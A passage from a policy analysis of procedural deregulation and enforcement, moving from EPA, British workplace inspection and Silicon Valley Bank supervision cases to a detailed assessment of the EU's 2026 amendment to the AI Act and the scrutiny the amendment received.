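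Recorded water pollution violations fell by about 20% over the same two months, but so many reports were missing that the drop is little evidence of cleaner water. An EPA spokesperson said in July that the agency had no data linking difficulties in reporting to higher discharges. This is weak reassurance, because the agency had just stopped penalising firms for failing to collect the data.

Inspections by state and local agencies fell less than the firms' own monitoring. The EPA's inspector general found that the national number of air compliance checks in fiscal year 2020 was only slightly below normal, although agencies did more of them remotely. At the largest polluters, the change in the number of checks ranged from a fall of 88% in one state or territory to a rise of 234% in another. Researchers could test the effect of enforcement better with these differences than with a national policy,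 because they could see whether pollution rose most where inspections fell most.

### Fewer workplace inspections in Britain

In March 2011 the British government published *Good health and safety, good for everyone*, a plan to reduce the burden of safety regulation. The plan required the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, to cut its proactive inspections (visits not prompted by an accident or complaint) by a third, or about 11,000 a year. Employers' legal duties stayed the same, and inspectors continued to investigate serious accidents.

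The case for the cut was that inspectors should spend their time where it prevents the most harm. Philip Hampton had made this argument in a 2005 review for the Treasury, which found that regulators inspected too many low-risk businesses. To see when this approach works, suppose a visit to a high-risk site prevents one injury and a visit to a low-risk site prevents 0.2.

| Plan | High-risk visits | Low-risk visits | Injuries prevented |
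|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 16,500 | 16,500 | 19,800 |
| Drop 11,000 low-risk visits | 16,500 | 5,500 | 17,600 |
| Drop 11,000 visits and move most of the rest to high-risk sites | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20,400 |

The regulator can prevent slightly more injuries with a third fewer visits, but only if it moves inspectors to the dangerous sites. If it merely stops visiting the safer ones, protection falls by 11%. The regulator also has to know which sites are dangerous, which it learns partly from inspections.

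The British plan allocated inspections only partly by risk. It kept proactive visits for sectors such as construction and waste but ended most of them in agriculture, which has one of the highest death rates of any industry. The government argued that visits there were unlikely to do much good. This is plausible because many farms are small and scattered, but it is different from saying that the risk is low. In *Transcending the deregulation debate?* (2013), the criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte were sceptical of the whole approach and argued that risk-based regulation had accompanied a general decline in enforcement.

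National figures show no obvious harm. About 175 workers died in accidents in the year to March 2011, compared with around 140 a year in the middle of the decade. But the year to March 2011 was unusually bad, and the improvement is small when measured from the year before, which had fewer than 150 deaths. Deaths had also been falling for decades before the cut.

Figures for non-fatal injuries are harder to interpret because the government changed the reporting rules at the same time. From April 2012, employers had to report an injury only if it kept the worker off normal duties for more than seven days, up from three, so reported injuries fell. A household survey, which the new rule did not affect, put non-fatal injuries at roughly 600,000 a year for much of the decade, with no clear rise after the cut.

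These numbers rule out a disaster, but a moderate loss of protection could easily go undetected. If the firms that lost a visit accounted for 5% of all injuries, and their injuries rose by the 9.4% that the California study implies, the national total would rise by less than 0.5%, which no household survey could detect. Deaths are no more informative, because a count of about 140 varies by around 12 from year to year through chance alone, and a 5% rise would add only seven deaths. Neither measure includes diseases caused by dust or chemicals, which may appear decades after exposure.

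In October 2012 the HSE also began to charge firms for the time it spent dealing with serious breaches. That raised the cost of being caught just as visits became rarer, so it may have offset some of the lost deterrence.

### The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank

Besides checking whether a bank obeys fixed rules, bank supervisors read its internal records, tell its managers what to fix, and can restrict its business if the managers don't comply. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized American banks, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank and one of the main supervisors, adjusted its own rules to match. Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the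 authorities closed the bank the next day.

The following month the Federal Reserve published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It put the first blame on the bank's managers and directors. It also criticised the supervisors, on three points that concern enforcement and not the content of the rules:

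- **Workload.** Between 2016 and 2022 the assets of the banking sector grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.
- **Burden of proof.** Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a critical conclusion.
- **Slowness.** The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had been preparing an enforcement agreement since the summer of 2022 and had not finished it. They had also planned to lower the bank's rating for interest rate risk, but it failed first.

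The burden of proof is the most relevant of these to procedural simplification, because it can change without an amendment to the law. If a supervisor has to document a problem for another six months before acting, the bank can continue during that time. When a bank is growing fast or a company updates its AI system every few weeks, the evidence may be out of date before the case is complete.

Critics challenged the review's independence and its conclusions. Barr favoured stricter regulation and was assessing the policies of his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who denied that his changes had caused the failure. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, said the review had been rushed and too narrow, and called for an independent one. Banking groups argued that supervisors already had the powers they needed but had spent too much effort on the bank's internal processes and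 too little on its exposure to interest rates. On that view, the examiners needed better priorities rather than more of the same supervision.

The review's evidence about pressure on staff came largely from interviews after the collapse. Supervisors who had missed a danger, or acted on it slowly, had an obvious reason to blame instructions from above. The 31 findings and the unfinished agreement are firmer evidence because they date from before the collapse. They show that supervision was slow, but do not establish that the policy change was the cause.

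Signature Bank in New York, which failed the same weekend, offers a rough comparison. Its federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, also concluded that it had acted too slowly and cited a shortage of examiners. So delay was not limited to the Federal Reserve or to Quarles's policies, and staffing may have mattered at least as much as the burden of proof.

The 2018 law also changed the substance of the rules, which makes the effect of weaker supervision harder to isolate. The Federal Reserve's review calculated that in December 2022 Silicon Valley Bank would have held about 9% less in easily sold assets than the earlier liquidity requirement demanded. But the old regime also had gaps. The main scenario in the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress tests assumed that short-term interest rates would stay close to zero, so a bank could have passed while remaining exposed to the rise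 in rates that ruined Silicon Valley Bank.

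## What did the EU's 2026 simplification change in the AI Act?

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring software and other listed high-risk uses were due to begin. It postpones those duties, changes several of them and cuts some of the associated records. It also gives the AI Office stronger powers and bans "nudification" apps. Its recitals, the non-binding introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law, describe these changes as making the Act easier to apply "without reducing the level of protection".

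Comparing the 2024 Act and the final law with the European Commission's November 2025 proposal helps to test that statement. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, described the proposal as confined to timing and procedure, with the duties for high-risk systems unchanged. That description does not fit the final law. Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's deepest cuts, but they added changes on machinery, "safety components" and overlapping product laws that the Commission had not proposed.

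### Later dates and missing standards

| Duty | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and exam scoring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
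| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

The final dates for high-risk systems are the latest that the Commission's plan would have allowed. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties for hiring software would have begun on 1 July, five months earlier than they now will. But companies now know the date, and they cannot delay it by persuading the Commission that the standards are not ready. The legislators were stricter than the Commission on marking AI-generated content, cutting the extra time to comply from six months to four.

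The legislators justified the postponement by pointing to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The lack of standards is a particular problem under product laws that let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed the relevant standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also followed standards or substitute Commission specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Until those exist, it has to use a notified body. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, points out in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that few notified bodies can assess a product under all the laws that apply to it.

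In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli gives the standards less weight as a reason for the delay. She argues that they are voluntary, so the Act could apply without them, but it cannot work without national authorities to enforce it. If she is right, governments postponed the duties partly because they had not put those authorities in place.

The extra time will help only if the standards bodies finish their work. They were still drafting in September 2026, and Raposo warns that a provider without a standard today may still lack one when the duties begin. The law requires the Commission to publish guidelines on overlaps with product laws by 1 August 2027, but it sets no deadline for the standards. Unlike the American railroads during their extension, providers don't have to reach any milestones before December 2027. The fixed date still puts some pressure on everyone, because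 the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready.

The simplification delayed the duties for listed uses by 16 months. Nobody has estimated how much harm the duties would have prevented in that time. In countries without a working authority, some providers would probably have ignored the duties, but others had reason to comply anyway, such as customers who asked for proof. Data protection and discrimination law still apply during the delay, but neither requires providers to test their software in the way the AI Act does.

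### A hiring system first sold in November 2027

Some products will escape the duties for much longer than 16 months. The 2024 Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. Postponing the duties also postponed the cut-off for this exemption, known as grandfathering, so it now covers systems that enter the market during the delay.

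If a company sells the first copy of a CV-sorting program in the EU on 15 November 2027, the high-risk duties that begin on 2 December do not apply to that program. Under recital 39, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" reached the EU market. The company can therefore sell the same program to hundreds more employers in 2028 and later without a conformity assessment, and the employers who use it are also exempt. A competitor that launches a nearly identical program on 3 December 2027 has to meet every requirement.

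The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, and the provider must then comply in full. But the amendment does not define a significant change to software. If the company retrains its program on new data every three months, regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts. A strict reading would make most exemptions short, because companies update AI products often, while a lenient one would let a product change in small steps for years and stay exempt. Either way, the company has a reason to put off any improvement large enough to end the exemption, even one that would make the program fairer.

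Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the systems' design has not changed. By then, the Act will fully protect someone applying for a job at a town hall, but it may not fully protect an applicant to a supermarket chain that uses an unchanged program made for private employers.

The European Center for Not-for-profit Law, a civil society group, expects providers of non-compliant systems to rush them to market before the deadline (ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026)). Providers do have an incentive to do this, but it is limited. An employer that could face a discrimination claim may prefer a system that has passed an assessment, and the provider of an exempt system will have to comply eventually if it wants to keep improving it.

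### Records and public information

| Record | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Simplified form for small and medium-sized firms | Same form for small mid-caps too | As proposed |
| Quality management system | Simplified version for the very smallest firms | For all small and medium-sized firms | For small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies |
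| Public registration of systems that providers declare exempt | Required | Abolished | Required, with two items fewer |
| Plan for monitoring a system after sale | Must follow a binding template | Guidance, with no date | Guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Complements the data protection assessment where the two overlap | No change | May refer to the data protection assessment or copy parts of it |

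A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objects that a company this size can still sell surveillance or hiring software that harms many people, so its size is a poor guide to the risk (EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026)). That is true, but the simplified form changes only how the company documents its system. Inspectors would lose little information if the Commission designs the form to require test results in a short table, but a good deal if the form accepts a sentence stating that the company carried out tests.

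The legislators narrowed the proposal on simplified quality management by excluding firms with partner or linked companies. Otherwise, a large group could have put its AI business in a small subsidiary and used the simplified version.

#### The register of self-declared exemptions

The Commission wanted to abolish the public register of systems that are used in high-risk fields but declared exempt by their providers, such as a program that only converts CVs to a standard layout. EDRi argued that without the register, authorities would not have known which providers had exempted themselves, so their right to ask for the supporting documents would have been of little use.

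Parliament and the Council kept the register but deleted the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. An entry still gives the system's purpose and the legal condition the provider relies on. A journalist can see that a company claims its hiring tool does only a "narrow procedural task", but not why the company thinks so or whether employers in her country can buy it.

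The small reduction in work for providers doesn't seem to justify the loss of information. A provider must still write a full assessment and give it to the authorities on request, so the change spares it little more than copying out a summary and listing some countries. But an official in Poland who wants to check exempt systems on the Polish market must first identify them. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council themselves call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

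#### Monitoring plans and impact assessments

Replacing the binding template for monitoring plans may do no harm and could help. Providers must still have a plan and follow it. A company that makes exam-scoring software needs to watch for different faults than one that makes surgical robots, and a single template might have led both to fill in boxes that did not suit them. But inspectors will find it harder to compare plans in different formats.

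The change to impact assessments mostly removes duplication. Certain users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, must assess how a system could affect people's rights. Many of them must also write a data protection assessment, and they may now refer to it where the two overlap. ECNL had recommended this in its guide. EDRi accepts it in principle but fears that some users will cite the data protection assessment and stop there. That assessment might cover the security of welfare claimants' files, for example, but not whether claimants can challenge an automated refusal. The AI Office must provide a questionnaire for the rights assessments and could reduce this risk by asking about such matters separately.

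### Access for rights bodies, codes and fines

Under the 2024 Act, a national equality body that suspected a hiring program of discrimination could demand the program's documentation from the company. It must now ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the authority does not already hold the documents, it must obtain them from the company. Legislators amended the proposal to require the authority to do this without undue delay. Rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

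The new route could combine the two authorities' knowledge, since the law requires them to cooperate. But it makes an independent body depend on another office's speed and priorities. EDRi worries most about systems used by the police and migration authorities, where outsiders have few other ways to learn what happened.

The amendment also changes how the Commission approves codes of practice, which are voluntary documents on how to meet certain duties, including those on marking AI-generated content and on general-purpose models. Previously, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a formal decision that must involve a committee of national governments. It now assesses a code itself, after considering the opinion of a board of national representatives. The effect on safety is probably small, because following a code never gave companies a legal presumption of compliance.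 For content marking, the Commission can still impose common rules if a code proves inadequate.

#### A smaller maximum fine

The Act limits each fine to either a fixed amount or a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover. For most companies the limit is the higher of the two, and for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower. The amendment gives small mid-caps the lower limit as well, except for banned practices. For a company with a turnover of €150 million, the maximum fines are:

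| Breach | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice (€35 million or 7%) | €35 million | €10.5 million | €35 million |
| High-risk duty (€15 million or 3%) | €15 million | €4.5 million | €4.5 million |
| Misleading information to authorities (€7.5 million or 1%) | €7.5 million | €1.5 million | €1.5 million |

In the deterrence model, if the chance of a penalty is 10%, the largest expected penalty for breaching a high-risk duty falls from €1.5 million to €450,000. A company with testing costs of €800,000 would have complied under the old maximum but would now save money by skipping the tests.

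This calculation probably overstates the loss. A fine of €15 million would be a tenth of the company's annual turnover, and since penalties must be proportionate, an authority might never have imposed one that large. The authority can also order the company to withdraw its product, which may cost more than any fine. The old rule also created an awkward jump in the maximum fine, from €1.5 million for a firm with a turnover of €50 million to €15 million once it outgrew the medium-sized category. The amendment delays most of that jump until later in a company's growth.

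The lower limit for misleading information is harder to defend. A company of this size can be fined up to €4.5 million if it admits skipping its tests, but at most €1.5 million for a false answer that hides this. The maximum fine for a false answer used to be half the maximum for the breach and is now a third.

### Changes to the duties themselves

#### Staff training

The Commission proposed to end companies' AI literacy duty and have governments "encourage" training instead. The law firm William Fry's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) described this as removing the direct burden on companies. Parliament and the Council restored only a weaker duty, to support staff's understanding of AI. Unlike the high-risk duties, the original literacy duty had already been in effect since February 2025.

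The legislators argued that a strict standard did not suit every kind of company that uses AI. The amendment does not change the high-risk chapter's separate requirement for competent human overseers, but that requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the meantime, an official who uses software to decide welfare claims may not have learned enough to recognise a bad recommendation. EDRi and ECNL both raise this kind of case.

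#### What counts as a safety component

AI inside a product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component" and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Under the amendment, software that serves only convenience, efficiency, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is.

In a lift, for example, software that decides which car to send to which floor would be exempt, but software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would not. Software that smooths the ride by adjusting the speed is less clear. The manufacturer may call it a comfort feature, but it counts as a safety component if a fault could injure someone. The clarification is useful in clear cases because it spares harmless software from costly duties. EDRi is concerned about the unclear cases, because the manufacturer makes the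 first judgement and an authority may not examine it until after an accident.

#### Machinery

For some products, including toys and medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. For others, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission has to write similar requirements into the laws covering those products. The amendment moves machinery from the first group to the second. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

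In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation describe a possible accident in which a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, the emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows why. They argue that the move leaves workers in limbo until 2028, and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, says the move is "not a technical adjustment".

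The unions are right that moving machinery out of the first group is a substantive change, but the move alone does not cause the gap before 2028. The amendment postponed the duties for AI in all such products until the same date, so the AI Act would not have covered the forklift any sooner if machinery had stayed in that group. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that manufacturers must also assess a machine's risks in the meantime, using current technical standards.

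The move makes more difference after August 2028, when the duties would have started automatically if machinery had stayed in the first group. Machinery will now have equivalent rules only if the Commission writes them in time, and other preparations for the Act have already run late. The rules may also be narrower. The Commission must carry over the requirements on matters such as risk management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. It does not have to carry over the AI Act's duties on employers that use high-risk systems, such as telling workers before introducing one. Workplace safety law may fill part of that gap.

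The legislators justify the move by arguing that machinery makers would otherwise have faced two overlapping sets of rules. A single set, enforced by inspectors who know the machines, could be easier to follow and no less safe. Until standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani reply that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace a missing one.

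#### Powers to limit other duties

For products still in the first group, the Commission can now limit almost any duty of high-risk providers, from risk management to human oversight, where a product law already covers it. The product law must give equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", so there may be disputes about whether a law that matches the AI Act on safety but not on discrimination qualifies. For instance, a medical device law could require a diagnostic program to be accurate on average without requiring it to work equally well for patients with darker skin. In that case, the separate condition that overall protection must not fall should prevent the Commission from dropping the AI Act's data requirements. The Commission must set any limits through delegated acts, which are binding rules that Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six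 if either asks for more time.

#### Sensitive data and real-world tests

Checking whether a hiring program rejects applicants from ethnic minorities more often requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law strictly protects. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to employers and other users, and to AI that is not high-risk. The Commission proposed to allow such use where "necessary", but the legislators restored the requirement that it be "strictly necessary".

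This could reduce discrimination, because bias sometimes appears only when an employer uses a program on its own applicants. But people may also lose some privacy. EDRi objects that more companies will hold highly sensitive data, that replacing names with codes does not reliably hide people's identities, and that regulators have little oversight of AI outside the high-risk class.

The amendment also lets companies test AI for more kinds of products in real-world conditions before sale. For products in the second group, such as cars, governments that allow these tests must set rules for them and agree a plan with each company. Governments also get another year, until August 2027, to open a regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop AI under official supervision. Raposo doubts that many companies will want to join, because a sandbox protects them from some fines but not from liability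 for harm.

### Where the law became stricter

#### The AI Office

The 2024 Act gave the AI Office some power over AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The amendment makes the Office the only enforcer for most of these systems and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The same rule applies when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group, so a developer cannot avoid the Office by selling its chatbot through a subsidiary. National authorities keep responsibility for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some uses in policing, border control, finance and the courts.

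Parliament and the Council wrote the AI Office's powers into the law, rather than leaving the Commission to define them later in an implementing act, as it had planned. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff, order access to an AI system, and require the company to preserve data. It can open an inquiry after a complaint from the public, and it must publish its decisions on breaches.

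It can also fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, even if the general list of fines sets no amount for that breach. To make a company cooperate, it can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is up to €5 million a day for a company with yearly sales of €36.5 billion. In the deterrence model, these powers raise both the chance of detection and the cost of a breach.

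The effect of these powers depends on whether the Office has the staff to use them. The Commission estimated that its plan required 53 full-time posts, of which it could fill 15 by moving existing staff. The final law provides for "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. A company can also end a case by offering binding commitments to comply. This may fix the problem faster than a fine would, but it deters other companies less.

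Giving one office sole responsibility also has a drawback. A national authority that suspects a large company's chatbot of breaking the rules can no longer act on its own. It has to send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to decide whether to use its powers. But a national authority with only a few AI specialists might never have taken on such a company.

#### Suppliers

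A company that turns somebody else's AI into a high-risk product needs to know how the original works. The 2024 Act already required the first provider to cooperate. The amendment specifies that this can include providing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. It also adds fines for refusing, which the Commission had not proposed. If a small firm adapts a general text-analysis program to score job applicants, it can now insist on seeing the faults the original developer has already found.

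A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly prohibiting customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers who do not want the extra work may put this ban in their standard terms. The ban could still protect people if customers obey it, but a customer who ignores it will build a high-risk product with less information.

A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. The amended rule expressly covers suppliers of AI models, and breaching it can now lead to a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover suppliers of open-source general-purpose models.

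#### The new bans

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI that creates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and AI that creates child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal contained neither ban. The rules for companies that sell AI differ from those for its users:

- A company may not sell an app intended for such images.
- A company may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and it lacks reasonable safeguards.
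- Someone who uses AI for the purpose of making such images breaks the rules even if the system itself is lawful.

A developer whose generator has effective filters does not break the law just because a skilled user rebuilds the software to remove them. But the developer must respond when it learns that people are getting round the filters by simpler means, such as rewording a request. The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

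Raposo, who criticizes most of the amendment, calls this a good rule that closes a real gap. EDRi agrees that the harm is severe but fears that cautious companies will also block lawful material, such as sexual health information and the work of consenting adults. The legislators reduced that risk by limiting the ban on intimate images to realistic depictions of identifiable people. They did not define exactly how good a filter must be, so companies will have to judge this themselves until authorities decide some cases.

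### Has protection fallen?

Whether the amendment reduced protection depends partly on the starting point. No high-risk duty applied in July 2026, so the amendment did not take away any protection that job applicants then had under that chapter of the Act. Compared with the 2024 timetable, however, they lost at least 16 months of that protection. The American court that struck down the delay to the chemical accident rule used the second comparison, which is the better one here because people could expect the duties to begin on the date in the law. The recitals refer to the level of protection that the Act's provisions "seek to achieve". A postponement leaves that aim unchanged, but people go without the protection until the duties apply.

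EDRi and its partners think the amendment rolled back safeguards before they had begun to apply. Raposo thinks that the Act still overregulates and that most of the changes are cosmetic. In her view, complicated and uncertain rules do not protect rights well, because companies apply them inconsistently and only the richest can afford lawyers to understand them. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found the same division over the EU's wider digital reforms. Industry complained that the reforms were too slow, and rights groups complained that they went too far.

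The main factual disagreement is about what the 2024 duties would have achieved in August 2026. If providers could have followed them, EDRi is right that people lost real protection. If the standards and authorities were so far behind that few providers would have complied properly, the loss was smaller, as Raposo's argument implies. Both think that the EU should have dealt with the causes of the delay and that moving the date does not do so. EDRi wanted earlier guidance and better-funded authorities, while Raposo wanted clearer and simpler rules.

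The claim that protection has not fallen is most convincing for the monitoring template and the combined impact assessments, which remove duplicate or ill-fitting work. The claim is hard to reconcile with the shorter register entries, which save companies almost nothing, or with the larger number of products exempt from the high-risk duties through grandfathering. For machinery and other regulated products, nobody can judge the claim until the Commission has written the rules it is required to issue.

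The stricter provisions do not cancel out these losses, because they mostly protect different people. The AI Office's new powers apply mainly to large developers and online platforms. They do not help a job applicant whose CV is screened by a program that a medium-sized company built on another firm's model and first sold in November 2027. The bans protect victims of sexual abuse, who had little protection under the original Act, but they do not address the safety of machinery, such as a forklift's brakes.

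## How much scrutiny did the EU changes receive?

The EU amended the AI Act in public. The Commission published its proposal, members of Parliament voted on the changes three times, and campaigners and companies commented throughout. But parts of the amendment still escaped scrutiny because nobody studied their likely effects or because objections arrived after the legislators had made up their minds.

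### Eight months from proposal to law

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 20 January 2026 | The EU's data protection authorities give their opinion |
| 13 February | Deadline for amendments in Parliament |
| 13 March | National governments agree their position in the Council |
| 18 March | Parliament's committees approve a report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions |
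| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position, and talks with the Council and Commission begin the same day |
| 7 May | The negotiators reach a deal |
| 16 June | Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | The Council approves it |
| 27 July | The amendment takes effect |
| 2 August | Original start of the high-risk duties for listed uses |

The process took 250 days, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The legislators hurried because the amendment could postpone the high-risk duties only if it took effect before 2 August. EU laws normally take effect 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August. The European Parliament and Council therefore shortened the wait to three days "as a matter of urgency".

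If the three-way talks had failed, the duties would have begun without finished standards and, in many countries, without an authority to enforce them. Parliament's committees and the Council both wanted to avoid that, and by mid-March they had backed the same fixed dates. The talks, which are held in private, therefore began with agreement on the biggest issue.

But the same act contained the postponement and dozens of other changes. In June, a member of Parliament who wanted more time for standards but disliked the shorter register entries could not easily support one without the other. Sending the text back would have risked missing the August date. This may help explain why more than a quarter of those voting abstained, though the count does not record their reasons. The EU could have postponed the duties in a short separate act and negotiated the rest afterwards, as it did with its corporate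 sustainability laws in April 2025.

The other half of the digital package offers a rough comparison. The Commission proposed these changes to data and cybersecurity law on the same day and with the same supporting document, but they faced no approaching deadline. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* that national governments did not agree their position on that half until 21 October 2026. The deadline probably explains only part of the difference. The Jacques Delors Centre mentions reports of a dispute in Parliament over who should handle the data file, and changes to privacy law tend to be contentious.

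### The Commission's evidence

The European Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment for the AI amendment. Such an assessment compares the options for a new law and estimates the effects of each. The Commission's own guidelines require one when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when the Commission has a choice between options. The Commission argued that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no options it could meaningfully compare.

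The second argument is hard to accept. Within four months, legislators and lobby groups had suggested fixed dates instead of a movable one, a shorter register entry instead of none, and grace periods of three or twelve months for marking AI-generated content instead of six. The first argument fits some of the changes, such as letting an assessment body apply once for approval under two overlapping laws, but not the proposal to end companies' duty to train staff. The Commission expected ending that duty to save €222.75 million a year, about half of the amendment's maximum estimated savings of €429.5 million, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

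Instead of an assessment, the Commission published a staff working document with the proposal. The document gave the reasons for each change, the views of companies and others, and how much money the changes would save. The Commission called part of this work an analysis of the "positive impacts". Critics wanted an equally careful estimate of what people might lose. In EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, the group and its allies complained of "weak evidence" and a rushed timetable.

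Apart from the postponement, most of the changes could have waited for a full assessment. The Commission could justify haste over the postponement by replying that a full assessment might have come too late to move the August date. Parliament shares some responsibility. In September 2025 it had urged the Commission to assess the impact of every legislative proposal, and it can commission a substitute assessment when the Commission does not produce one. Parliament did so for a proposal on migrant smuggling, but its research service's March briefing on the AI amendment lists only general background papers.

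### Whom the Commission consulted

The Commission's written consultations drew 1,337 responses. Of these, 718 came from three earlier consultations, on AI adoption, cybersecurity and data policy, which included questions about simplification. A panel of small and medium-sized firms supplied another 106. The remaining 513 came from a four-week call for evidence on the whole digital package, which closed five weeks before the Commission published its proposal.

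The call mentioned smoother application of the AI Act, the needs of small mid-caps and overlaps with other laws. Respondents could hardly have guessed from that description that the Commission would propose to stop registering self-exempted systems. Support for changing the law at all was also mixed in the replies. Business groups wanted later dates, campaigners and citizens opposed them, and small firms asked for guidance and support tools more than for legal changes.

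The legislators themselves added the ban on "nudification" apps and the transfer of machinery to its own safety law. Neither went through these consultations as a proposal, but both were prominent in the later debate. In March, business associations wrote to the legislators asking them to regulate AI in products through product laws. In April, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the consumer organisation BEUC were among the signatories of a joint letter on the same part of the Act, published by the hospital federation HOPE (2026). Critics feared that Parliament's version would weaken protection for patients. In the end, the legislators moved only machinery.

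### The Ombudsman's findings on earlier packages

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about how EU institutions work. In April 2025, eight campaign groups, including ClientEarth, complained about the Commission's preparation of "Omnibus I", which reduced companies' sustainability duties. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined their complaint together with others about proposals on farm policy and migrant smuggling. On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the AI amendment, she found that the Commission's shortcomings in these cases amounted to maladministration.

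The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) found that the Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations on the grounds that the proposals were urgent, but its rules did not define urgency. The Commission also kept poor records of its reasons and published supporting evidence late. On Omnibus I, it gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment.

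The European Commission (2026) replied in February that it would consider clearer criteria for urgency, record its reasons for exemptions, and publish supporting evidence within three months of a proposal. In April it listed its criteria, one of which was a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho called this too vague. She also warned that three months could be too long to inform the debate. On the AI file, evidence published three months after the proposal would have come six days after Parliament's deadline for amendments. She closed the cases on 23 June, a week after Parliament's final vote on the AI amendment, and promised to monitor what the Commission did next.

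None of these cases covered the digital package, and the findings only partly apply to it. The Commission skipped the AI assessment because it considered the changes technical, so a clearer definition of urgency would not have helped. It also published its supporting document on time.

The Commission's April plan also creates a category of "targeted initiatives", which matters more for future changes to AI law. These initiatives make an existing law work better without significantly altering its objectives. The Commission described the AI amendment in much the same way. Anjinho could not yet judge the category because the Commission had not explained how its rules would apply to such proposals.

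The European Ombudsman took her findings to Parliament's legal affairs committee in September 2026, in a speech published as *Ombudsman findings regarding urgent decision making and better regulation*. A month later, *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, objected that the Commission's revised rules would let a single commissioner grant exemptions from consultation. The Ombudsman does not appear to have ruled on the AI amendment itself. Her November request, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), concerns the organisations that write the technical standards.

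### Two changes to the same register

The Commission's plan to stop registering self-exempted systems met early, organised opposition. In January the EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's two data protection bodies, warned that it would give providers an incentive to claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny. In February, 52 organisations and eight individuals signed Access Now's letter *A call to EU legislators*. They argued that authorities would not notice if providers claimed 3,000 exemptions in one country and six in another, and that careless companies could undercut responsible ones. They also pointed out that registration took a provider at most two and a half hours.

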